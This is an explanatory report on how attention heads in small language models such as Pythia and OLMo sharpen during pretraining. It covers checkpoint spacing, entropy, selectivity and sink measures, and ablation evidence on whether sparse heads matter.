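# How attention heads become sparse during the training of small language models

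## What does an attention head do, and what can saved checkpoints show?

An attention head carries information from one place in a text to another. It is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and even a small model has dozens of heads. Before training, each head spreads its weight almost evenly over all the earlier words in a text. By the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, many heads place most of their weight on one word or a few. This report calls that concentration "sparse attention". The term also refers to designs that block some connections between words. The heads discussed below have no such restriction and become sparse through training. Researchers can follow the change because a few groups have published copies of their models from many points in training.

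### From text to a table of weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

The model represents each position in the text as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. At first, this vector represents only the token at that position. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the model uses its final state at each position to predict the next token. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and a set of attention heads, which are the only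 components that move information between positions.

A head begins by multiplying the residual vector at each position *i* by three learned matrices, which gives a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. Queries and keys determine where the weight goes. The head compares the query at position *i* with the key at position *j* to obtain a score:

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the division keeps scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries. The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, the QK matrix, except that many models insert an adjustment for position between the two.

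A causal mask then discards every score for which *j* is later than *i*. Without it the model could simply read off the token it has to predict. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, i)]

Finally, the head takes the weighted average of the values, a(i, 1)v₁ + … + a(i, i)vᵢ. An output matrix converts this average into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream at position *i*.

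Take the text "rivers carry silt", with each word as one token, and suppose that at "silt" the scores are 1 for "rivers", 3 for "carry" and 0 for "silt" itself. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 1, which sum to 23.80, and division gives weights of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. If the scores at "carry" are 0.5 and 0, the whole attention pattern looks like this:

| Querying token | rivers | carry | silt |
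|---|---|---|---|
| rivers | 1 | masked | masked |
| carry | 0.622 | 0.378 | masked |
| silt | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |

Because of the exponential, a token that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 7.4 times its weight. In a long text, that lead can still leave the token with only a small share of the total weight. To hold half the weight against 2,047 other tokens that all score zero, a token needs a score of about 7.6.

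A new head, by contrast, has small scores, because its query and key matrices start as small random numbers centred on zero. The softmax turns nearly equal scores into nearly equal weights. For example, scores of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.01 give weights of 0.338, 0.328 and 0.334. A rough calculation shows that in a longer text the weights are uneven but still spread widely. If the entries of the residual vector have a typical size of 1 after the rescaling that precedes each layer, and the random matrix entries have a variance of 0.4 divided by the vector's length, then the entries of queries and keys have a variance of 0.4, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the average weight in the last row is about 0.05 per cent, and even a token whose score is four standard deviations above the mean would get only about 0.2 per cent.

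Heads can keep attending roughly uniformly for some time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted the attention patterns of two heads just before and just after a model learned to continue a repeated sequence. Both patterns were roughly uniform in the earlier checkpoint. In the later one, one head attended to the previous token and the other to the tokens the model had to copy.

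### Three patterns that recur

In the text "Yesterday Ms Kowalski rang and Ms", again with one token per word, the final "Ms" has its own row of weights.

A previous-token head puts most of that row's weight on "and", the token just before. It does the same at every position, so from "rang" it attends to "Kowalski", and its large weights in the full table form a diagonal line one place to the left of the main diagonal. This requires information about position. Many models supply it by rotating part of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score can vary with the distance between two tokens.

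An induction head puts its attention weight on "Kowalski" because that token followed the earlier "Ms". It copies information from that position, which raises the probability that "Kowalski" comes next. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) writes the rule as AB … A → B. The head has to match the current "Ms" with a position whose preceding token was "Ms", but the residual vector at "Kowalski" does not at first hold any information about the preceding token. In the standard account, a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds that information, so the two kinds of head work together.

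A first-token head puts the weight on the first word, here "Yesterday", whatever that word is. The token that receives this attention is called an attention sink. Xu calls such heads "BOS-attractor" heads, after the beginning-of-sequence marker that opens the text in some models.

All three patterns are sparse and may look similar on a measure of spread such as entropy, but only the induction head selects tokens by their content. A rise in concentration alone is therefore weak evidence that heads have learned to find relevant words.

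### The Pythia checkpoints

Each training step runs a batch of text through the model and updates its weights once. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved after a given step. A researcher can run the same text through a series of checkpoints and record the attention patterns from each. Because the text is fixed, any difference between the patterns comes from the weights.

Most of the evidence on attention during training comes from Pythia, a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues introduced in *Pythia* (2023) for this kind of research. The original eight sizes range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). All were trained on the same data in the same order, so at a given step every size has processed the same text. The data come from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English documents. GPT-3 alternated dense layers with layers that restrict attention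 by design, but Pythia uses dense attention in every layer, so any sparsity in its attention is learned.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

The 1B model, which appears in much of the later evidence, has fewer heads than the 160M model, so the number of heads does not rise steadily with model size. Each head makes up 0.8 per cent of the 1B model's total. Some training conditions also differ between models at the same step number. The peak learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step, is about eight times as high for the 70M model as for the 12B model.

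Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, before training; ten at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512; and 143 at every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step uses a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. The number of tokens processed by a given step is therefore the step number times 2,097,152, and the share of training completed is the step number divided by 143,000.

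| Step | Tokens processed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 0.0007% |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 7.0% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

Published conversions are worth checking against this rule. Xu's table gives 8.4 million tokens for step 8 and 67 million for step 64, half the correct values, though both steps come before the formation of any head that Xu reports. Step numbers also differ in a preliminary release of the suite, which Biderman and colleagues replaced in March 2023. In that release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models processed 4 million tokens per step, so the same step number corresponds to twice as much text. Every model also has a second copy, trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate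 documents. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so training reaches the end of it near step 99,000 and repeats text from it for the last third of the run.

The checkpoints follow the early changes closely up to step 512, but there are only two, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, between step 512 and step 3,000. The amount of text processed grows almost sixfold over that gap, and much of the interesting change happens in or near it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on standard tests improved most after about step 1,000. They connect this with earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, who placed the formation of induction heads at about 2.5 billion tokens, and by Tigges and colleagues, who saw several kinds of specialised head appear in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens.

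At Pythia's batch size, 2.5 billion tokens is about step 1,190, between the checkpoints saved at steps 1,000 and 2,000. A head that formed there in fifty steps would look the same as one that took nine hundred, since both would be absent at the first checkpoint and present at the second. A change described as "sudden" may therefore have taken hundreds of steps. Baherwani and colleagues date an ability's arrival to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without it and the first with it. This is a sensible convention, but here it can be wrong by up to 500 steps, or a billion tokens.

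### Repeated runs, and other model families

The original suite is also limited to one run per size on each dataset. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so a single run can't show whether a pattern is regular or due to chance. Biderman and colleagues considered repeated runs but decided against them because of the cost. Van der Wal and colleagues later partly filled this gap by training nine more models at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). With the originals, that makes ten runs per size and fifty in all, each with the full set of 154 checkpoints.

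Each run has its own seed, the number that sets the random choices. The seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either. The 160M size has six extra runs that vary only one of the two. Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in training loss and ended as outliers in accuracy, so they can distort an average over all ten. There are no repeated runs above 410M, so findings about the 1B model can't be checked across seeds.

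OLMo and OLMoE, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), allow comparison with Pythia. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 smaller feed-forward networks instead of one and sends each token through eight of them. According to Xu, the first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B (the July 2024 version) comes at 2 billion tokens and that of OLMoE at 20 billion. These checkpoints are only 0.07 and 0.4 per cent of the way through training runs of about 3 trillion and 5 trillion tokens, but they are late in terms of tokens processed. OLMoE's first checkpoint corresponds roughly to Pythia's step 10,000. If OLMoE's induction heads needed about as much text as Pythia's, they had already formed by then, so the public checkpoints cannot show them forming.

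The records for OLMo 1B also disagree. An example file name in AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) pairs step 1,000 with 4 billion tokens, while Xu gives 2 billion. Xu's figure is more plausible, because at 4 million tokens a step, the 1,454,000 steps Xu lists would total 5.8 trillion tokens, nearly twice the 3.05 trillion AI2 reports. The disagreement over training data is more serious. Xu attributes differences between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture on the basis that both were trained on the same corpus, DCLM, but AI2 says OLMo was trained on Dolma 1.7. If AI2 is right, the differences could also come from the training data.

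AI2's newer *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* partly makes up for the late start, with a checkpoint at step 0 and then one every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) up to step 37,000. These checkpoints come from a rerun that began with the same weights as the official model but does not match it exactly. There are none between step 0 and step 1,000, where Pythia has ten.

### Ablation and patching

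Checkpoints alone show that a pattern and an ability appeared at about the same time, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the pattern. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component and measure how much worse the model performs. Xu, for instance, sets the output of a group of heads to zero and compares the drop in performance with that from zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

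Researchers patch a model by copying an internal quantity from one run or checkpoint into another and seeing what changes. Baherwani and colleagues copy a head's attention pattern from the first checkpoint that can do a task into the same head at the previous checkpoint, then measure how much the probability of the correct token rises.

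## How is sparsity in attention measured from one checkpoint to the next?

Researchers use "sparse" to describe concentrated attention weights and designs that block some connections, but also attention scores and weight matrices. The QK matrix splits into singular-vector terms that each contribute to the score between two tokens. That score can be sparse, meaning that a few terms supply most of it, and a measure called S(v) captures this. A weight matrix is sparse when most of its entries are zero. Only concentrated attention weights and sparse attention scores are relevant to how heads sharpen in an ordinary dense model.

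A model can have sparse weights without having sparse attention. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models whose weights are mostly zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. One head in these models helps to count how deeply brackets are nested. Its query is zero, so all its scores are equal and its attention is uniform. Terminology also varies between groups. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) use "explicit sparsity" for designs such as mixture-of-experts layers, which don't limit the tokens a head can attend to.

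### Measures of a single row

Entropy is the most common measure of how widely a row of attention weights is spread. For the query at position *i*:

H(i) = −[a(i, 1) ln a(i, 1) + … + a(i, i) ln a(i, i)]

A weight of zero adds nothing to the entropy sum. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln *i*, when all *i* available tokens share the weight equally. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Some studies use base 2 and report bits, which gives numbers about 1.44 times as large.

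Nats are hard to picture, but the exponential of the entropy, exp H, gives the effective number of tokens attended. A row with an effective number of 10 is as spread out as a uniform row over 10 tokens. Dividing entropy by ln *i* gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of available tokens. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) uses normalised entropy and counts the querying token as available.

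Two other measures use the sizes of the attention weights directly. Muhtar and colleagues measure the share of weights below a small threshold. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) adds up the weight on the *n* most attended positions, usually called top-k mass.

Suppose a query at position 64 can attend to 64 tokens. The table compares three possible rows of attention weights. In the middle one, one token has a weight of 0.9 and the other 63 share the remaining 0.1 equally.

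| Measure | Uniform | 0.9 on one token | 0.5 on each of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 4.16 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of tokens | 64 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Share of weights under 0.01 | 0% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| Top-1 mass | 0.016 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Top-2 mass | 0.031 | 0.902 | 1 |

In the middle row, the favoured token contributes 0.9 × ln(1/0.9), or 0.095 nats, to the entropy, and the other 63 tokens together contribute 0.1 × ln 630, or 0.645 nats. Most of the entropy therefore comes from a tenth of the weight, which is why the row has an effective number of about 2 even though one token dominates it. A row divided equally between two tokens has nearly the same entropy, but its top-1 mass is 0.5 rather than 0.9.

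These numbers would stay the same if the 0.9 moved to a different token, whether or not that token was relevant. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* gives the same caution about its own entropy measurements.

Another weakness of the threshold measure is that it depends on text length. At 64 positions, a uniform weight is 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01. At 2,048 positions it is 0.0005, so the measure counts every weight in a uniform row as negligible. Muhtar and colleagues use the measure to study how attention becomes sparser in longer texts, but it would rise with length even if attention stayed uniform. Their formula, as printed, also divides by the full square table, including the masked half. On a 64-token text, the masked zeros alone would give a sparsity of 49 per cent.

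### Averages over positions, heads and texts

A study has to combine the entropies of thousands of rows, and how it combines them can change the result. The maximum entropy of a row depends on its position. The query at position 1 can attend only to itself, so its entropy is always 0. The maximum is 0.69 nats at position 2 and rises to 4.16 at position 64. A head that attends uniformly at every position therefore has an average entropy of only about 3.21 nats over the 64 rows, and comparing that average with 4.16 would wrongly suggest that the head had begun to concentrate.

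The same problem arises when texts differ in length. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages unnormalised entropy over all queries, and one of its samples contains texts of 10 to 3,000 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would average about 1.5 nats on the shortest text and 7.0 on the longest. The paper also uses a version that divides each head's score by the average for its layer, which removes much of the effect because all the heads in a layer process the same text.

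The maximum entropy of an attention row depends on how many tokens it can attend to, and studies account for this in different ways. *Integral Transformer* (2025) uses the entropy of the last token only, since that token can attend to the most others. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) normalises each row and, as a check, also restricts the calculation to the first 256 visible positions and rescales their weights to sum to 1. Any average of normalised rows has to leave out position 1, where both the entropy and its maximum are zero.

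Even normalised entropy depends somewhat on row length. If the head that puts 0.9 of its weight on one token does the same in a row of 2,048 positions, its entropy rises from 0.74 to 1.09 nats and its effective number from 2.1 to 3.0, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.18 to 0.14. The head looks more diffuse by the first two measures and sharper by the third, although the weight on its top token is the same. It is therefore safest to compare rows of the same length.

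The result also depends on whether entropy is calculated before or after averaging. *Counting on Thinking* calculates entropy for each head and then averages the results. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* first averages the attention weights of all the heads in a layer, then calculates entropy from the combined row. This can reasonably describe a layer, but it hides sparse heads. If eight heads each put all their weight on a different token, every head has an entropy of 0, while the combined row has an entropy of 2.08 nats and an effective number of 8. Averaging patterns over texts hides the sparsity of induction heads in the same way, because their target changes from one text to the next.

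### Selectivity and the sink metric

Unlike entropy, selectivity depends on which position gets the weight. It is the weight on a chosen target position divided by the average weight on the other positions. For the row with 0.9 on one token, selectivity is 567 if that token is the target and 0.1 if the target is any other token.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) calculates each head's selectivity for six kinds of target, including the previous token, the first token and the token that an induction head should find. Each head is assigned to the class with the highest selectivity, if that value is at least 30. A head needs a selectivity of at least 50 to count as part of an induction circuit, and at least 100 to count as part of a previous-token circuit.

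A head can meet these thresholds while its attention is far from sparse. On a 256-token sequence, a head reaches an induction selectivity of 50 with about 16 per cent of its weight on the target and the rest spread evenly. The entropy of that row is 5.08 nats out of a possible 5.55, which corresponds to an effective number of about 160 tokens. Selectivity can therefore show that a head has started to favour a position long before its attention becomes concentrated.

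Xu's paper also defines selectivity in two ways. In the printed formula, Xu divides by the weight each position would have under uniform attention, so with one target in 256 tokens no head could exceed 255. Yet Xu reports a previous-token selectivity of 81,792 for a head in Pythia 160M. In another experiment, Xu divides by the measured attention to other positions. This formula has no ceiling and probably produced the larger figures. The choice of formula makes little difference near the thresholds, but it makes very high values hard to compare between studies.

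The threshold of 50 came from Pythia 410M, where ablating every head above it reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction test to zero. Xu also checked the threshold on Pythia 1B, where three heads exceeded it and accounted for 94 per cent of the effect of ablation. A threshold of 30 gave six heads and a fuller circuit. But the intact 1B model gets only about 4 per cent of these test items right, so the check measures the loss of a small amount of accuracy.

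*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measures attention sinks by averaging the weight that the first token receives from all positions in a text. A head counts as having a sink if this average exceeds 0.3, and the sink metric is the share of heads that qualify. Gu and colleagues compute it on 100 sequences, all 64 tokens long because they found that the metric tends to fall as texts get longer. At that length, a head that spreads its attention evenly averages 0.07. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

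Because the sink metric uses a cutoff, a small change in attention can cause a large change in the metric. If every head's average moved from 0.28 to 0.32 between two checkpoints, the metric would go from 0 to 100 per cent. The metric is not interchangeable with Xu's count of first-token heads, because on 256 tokens a selectivity of 30 requires only about 11 per cent of the weight to fall on the first token.

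### A procedure for comparing checkpoints

A study should use the same token sequences at every checkpoint and compare each head with itself at the same position. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* does this with 300 shared examples at each of two lengths and three training runs per configuration. It also calculates a rank correlation between the attention weights at two checkpoints, which is useful because a head can move its attention to entirely different tokens without any change in entropy.

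The sequences should include both natural and synthetic text. In synthetic text the researcher knows where an induction head ought to attend, but the model may behave differently on such unusual input. Gu and colleagues found large differences of this kind in fully trained models:

| Model | Sink metric, natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
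| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The topic of natural text made a negligible difference. Repetition had a strong effect on the Mistral and LLaMA models because it gives every position the same internal state, so the first token no longer stands out.

The query's position in the text also needs to vary. Xu classified heads in a 124-million-parameter model at the last position of a 256-token sequence and then at four earlier positions. Seven of the nine heads that attended to the previous token at the last position kept that label at all five positions, as did 11 of the 14 heads that attended to their own position. About a fifth of the labels based on one position were therefore unreliable.

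Measurements should begin with the untrained model, because its attention is already slightly uneven, which might otherwise look like an early effect of training. Random scores with a standard deviation of 0.4, the rough estimate for a new head, reduce entropy by about 0.08 nats from its maximum, which lowers the effective number on 64 positions from 64 to 59. Top-1 mass is affected more because it is the largest of many random weights. It would be about 0.04, more than twice the uniform value. For selectivity, Xu makes a similar comparison by measuring attention to randomly chosen target positions, with 500 draws per model.

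The results for individual heads should accompany any average. If the mean normalised entropy of Pythia 1B's 128 heads falls from 1.0 to 0.8, every head may have sharpened slightly, or 26 heads may have become completely sparse while the other 102 stayed uniform. A histogram of per-head entropy would distinguish these cases.

Attention to the first token needs to be reported separately. One simple method is to record the first token's weight, remove it, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 and recalculate entropy. In the earlier example, the effective number rises from about 2 to 63 if the 0.9 was on the first token, which means the head is diffuse apart from its sink, but stays at about 2 if the 0.9 was on a later token. This method misses some sinks, since some models also attend heavily to punctuation or to words such as "and" and "of".

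In models with many sinks, classifying each head only by its strongest pattern can hide other patterns. A head may attend mainly to the first token and still have a clear preference for induction targets. Xu therefore screens every head for induction separately, whatever its class.

The next decision is which heads to follow. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) picks a head in the finished model and traces it back through earlier checkpoints. This shows how that head developed but misses any head that did the same work earlier and then stopped. The omission could matter, because in every model that *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines, the three most important heads for grammatical number at step 2,000 are not the same three at step 143,000. Screening all the heads again at every checkpoint, as Xu does, avoids the problem.

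A study should also record the effect of each head's output, because attention alone can make a head seem to have declined when its effect has grown. In the 410M model in *Copying Before Suppression*, the selected head's attention to its target fell from 0.722 at step 3,000 to 0.336 at the end of training, while the measured effect of its output became more than eight times as large.

Several training runs are necessary because heads with the same number may do different jobs in different runs. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories that included a retrieval task. The heads that stood out during learning were in the first layer in one run and in the last three layers in the other five. Comparisons between seeds should therefore be based on distributions or functions, not head numbers.

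Early checkpoints need 32-bit arithmetic. Xu uses it for the early Pythia 1B checkpoints because selectivity came out undefined in 16-bit, and attributes this to attention values too small for the format. That is puzzling, because a uniform weight over 256 tokens is about 0.004 and the 16-bit format goes down to about 0.00000006. But 16-bit numbers have only about three significant digits, too few to capture the small differences between weights in a head early in training. In a very sharp head, the smallest weights can indeed round to zero.

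### Narrow tests and broad text

Even a careful procedure can mislead if it tests a head on only one kind of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for examining a head's attention across a broad sample of text, and use it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. They conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

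One example is a head that earlier work had linked to measuring line width, which attends from one line break to the previous one. On broader text, the same head also connects the two tokens that make up a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, and connects the pieces of long words. This description was still incomplete, since the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986 when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt. Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It seems to have a more general role in repeating earlier content.

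The tests for induction heads have the same weakness. The usual synthetic score measures attention on repeated random strings. Luger and colleagues calculate a similar score on ordinary text, but it still requires the same token to appear twice. It therefore misses a head that uses rhyme to attend from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". A checkpoint study that relied on either score could show when literal copying appears but miss looser forms of matching.

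It can also be difficult to tell whether a head is attending to something relevant. In one text, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had added information about Zambia at the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. The attention pattern alone doesn't show this connection. These are a few case studies from one finished model, so they don't show how common such heads are or when in training the extra behaviours appear.

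### Why low entropy does not show that a head matters

Some studies assume that sharper heads are more useful. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) ranks heads by entropy and keeps the lowest-entropy heads as the most informative. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead treat low entropy as a possible sign that a head is inactive.

A head that puts 0.9 of its attention weight on a token whose value vector is near zero adds very little to the residual stream. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models by removing the heads each one selected and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best single measure was the size of a head's output relative to the average in its layer, which ranked first for 8 models and in the top three for 13. On average, they could remove more than 12 per cent of heads while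 keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. A measure based on attention to the first token missed many of these heads.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from three models and found that removing those with the highest first-token attention had little effect on MMLU scores. Pruning such heads at a ratio of 12.5 per cent reduced Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight tests from 0.648 to 0.641. At a ratio of 25 per cent, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 0.673 to 0.631, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that process several media, removing heads with similar sink scores could change performance in opposite directions.

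Diffuse heads can matter as well. The bracket-counting head of Gao and colleagues has to average over the whole text to work. In the language model Qwen3-0.6B, *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found that heads with consistently low entropy stayed close to the current token, while high-entropy heads attended to tokens that mattered for the reasoning. The comparison involves only three low-entropy and four high-entropy heads. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, provide broader evidence from a 124-million-parameter model. The quarter of heads whose patterns varied least between texts were more diffuse than other heads in the same layers. Replacing each of these heads' patterns with its average did less damage than removing the heads, when both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the diffuse averaging was evidently useful.

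A head that favours the correct token may not be important to the task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested Pythia 1B on sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". Ablating the five heads that most strongly favoured "Anna" over "Tom" raised accuracy from 90 to 97 per cent. Ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it by about 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so the improvement may be noise, but there was no sign of harm. Ablating the previous-token heads cut accuracy by 82 points.

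The favoured-name heads did contribute to accuracy, however. When Xu ablated them together with a group of heads that attended to the repeated name, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, a larger drop than the 33 points from ablating the repeated-name heads alone. Other heads had apparently compensated when only the favoured-name heads were ablated, so ablating one group at a time can understate what its heads contribute.

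## When during pretraining does attention become concentrated overall?

Attention, averaged over a whole model, seems to become concentrated very early in pretraining. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *S3*, ran the same texts through the public checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B and found that the entire fall in attention entropy came within about the first 2 per cent of training steps. That is about 2,860 of 143,000 steps, or 6.0 billion tokens. The average then stayed close to its final level.

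The checkpoint spacing makes this timing imprecise. The figure of about 2 per cent probably refers to the checkpoint at step 3,000, and the average could have levelled off at any time in the preceding thousand steps. Still, the timing falls within the period when Tigges and colleagues saw specialised heads appear.

### The texts behind the Pythia curve

The curve comes from only ten texts. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, wrote them while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Ma and colleagues took one window of 1,024 tokens from each text and used the same windows at every checkpoint. A head that attended uniformly would have an average entropy of about 5.9 nats over the rows of such a window, so entropy can fall well below that as attention becomes concentrated.

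The choice of text probably affects the result. A reasoning trace repeats numbers, variables and whole phrases as the model checks its work. Heads that match repeated tokens therefore find more matches than they would in ordinary prose, which may make the fall larger. Heads that specialise in dialogue, names or program code could also sharpen much later without affecting the average on ten pieces of mathematics. The windows are half the length of the sequences Pythia trained on, and there are no repeated runs at this size to check the timing.

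Ma and colleagues wanted the curve for a theoretical argument, which assumes that pretraining leaves a head's entropy at a local minimum as long as the query matrix changes only within the directions it already uses. The flat curve is useful as a description of average entropy, but it is weak support for this assumption. The average could stay flat while some heads sharpen and others spread out. Training also minimises prediction error, which can stop improving at any level of entropy.

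### Scores that keep growing

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, found a much slower change in Pythia 12B. They tracked the standard deviation of attention scores, because more widely spread scores produce a sharper softmax. In some heads, this spread was still growing late in training, roughly as the cube root of training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate. OLMo models behaved the same way. At a constant learning rate, cube-root growth would multiply the spread by about 3.7 from 2 per cent of the way through training to the end.

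This finding and the early plateau could both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the growth occurs in some heads and the plateau is an average over many. Once a head is sharp, its scores can also grow a lot with little effect on entropy. If one token's score is 12 points higher than those of 1,023 others, it already has 99.4 per cent of the weight, and the entropy of the row is 0.08 nats. Doubling the lead to 24 points removes nearly all of that entropy, but a drop of 0.08 would hardly show in an average that began near 6. The two studies also used models of different sizes, so the best test would be to measure both quantities for every head of one model.

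### Deep layers first, and a first layer that stays diffuse

An average over the whole model also combines layers that change at different times. For *Sparse Growing Transformer*, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Baidu trained a 573-million-parameter model with 16 layers of 16 heads each from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of web text. They recorded the normalised entropy of each head on the last input token and found that it generally fell. Early in training, the order of the layers from most to least diffuse hardly changed.

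The layers differed more clearly in how far their heads diverged from one another, measured as the variance of entropy among the 16 heads in each layer. Heads diverged earlier in deeper layers. The variance rose quickly and then declined in deep layers, while it rose steadily in shallow ones.

They interpret this variance as a sign that heads are taking on different functions, but a simpler explanation is that heads sharpen one after another, which would produce the same rise and decline whatever their functions. If all 16 heads start with a normalised entropy of 1, the variance is 0. If eight of them then drop to 0.2, the variance rises to 0.16, and if the other eight follow, it returns to 0. The curves come from a single training run and show that deep layers begin to sharpen unevenly before shallow ones.

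The first layer was an exception. The normalised entropy of all its heads stayed near 1 throughout training, meaning their attention remained almost uniform.

This timing is hard to compare with Pythia's because the runs differ so much in length. The table shows 6 billion tokens, the point at which Pythia's average levelled off, as a share of each run. It includes Li and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model, discussed below.

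| Model | Tokens per step | Tokens in the whole run | Share of the run at 6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.10 million | 300 billion | 2% |
| 573M model | 4.19 million | 21 billion | 28% |
| 124M model | 0.49 million | 2.5 billion | not reached |

A statement such as "attention concentrates in the first 2 per cent of training" therefore can't be applied to other models. If the number of tokens sets the timing, the same fall would last for more than a quarter of the 573M run. The number of updates and the learning rate probably matter too, and these runs don't separate the effects of the three.

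Finished models differ in which layers have the sharpest attention. In Pythia 12B, Liu and colleagues found the lowest average entropies in later layers, where some heads were extremely sharp. They compared each head with a rough theoretical boundary between diffuse and peaked attention. For random scores over *n* tokens, the boundary is a standard deviation of √(2 ln *n*). With 2,048 tokens, the boundary is about 3.9, roughly ten times the 0.4 estimated earlier for an untrained head.

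*Sparse Growing Transformer* reports a less regular pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, averaged over samples from 11 kinds of task. Attention entropy dropped sharply over the first layers, rose and fell through the middle layers, then rose again before a final decline. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine how concentrated a layer's attention becomes.

The first layer isn't always completely diffuse either. In Qwen3-0.6B, only three of its 16 heads had a normalised entropy above 0.5 on all 11 tasks. Masking these three and one diffuse head in the second layer reduced the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32 to 7, while masking three very sharp heads reduced it only to 29.

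The researchers also masked four random groups of heads, and the score never fell below 27. But no random group contained more than one first-layer head, so the damage may have come from removing first-layer heads rather than diffuse ones. One random group also included a head from the diffuse set, although the researchers say they excluded those heads.

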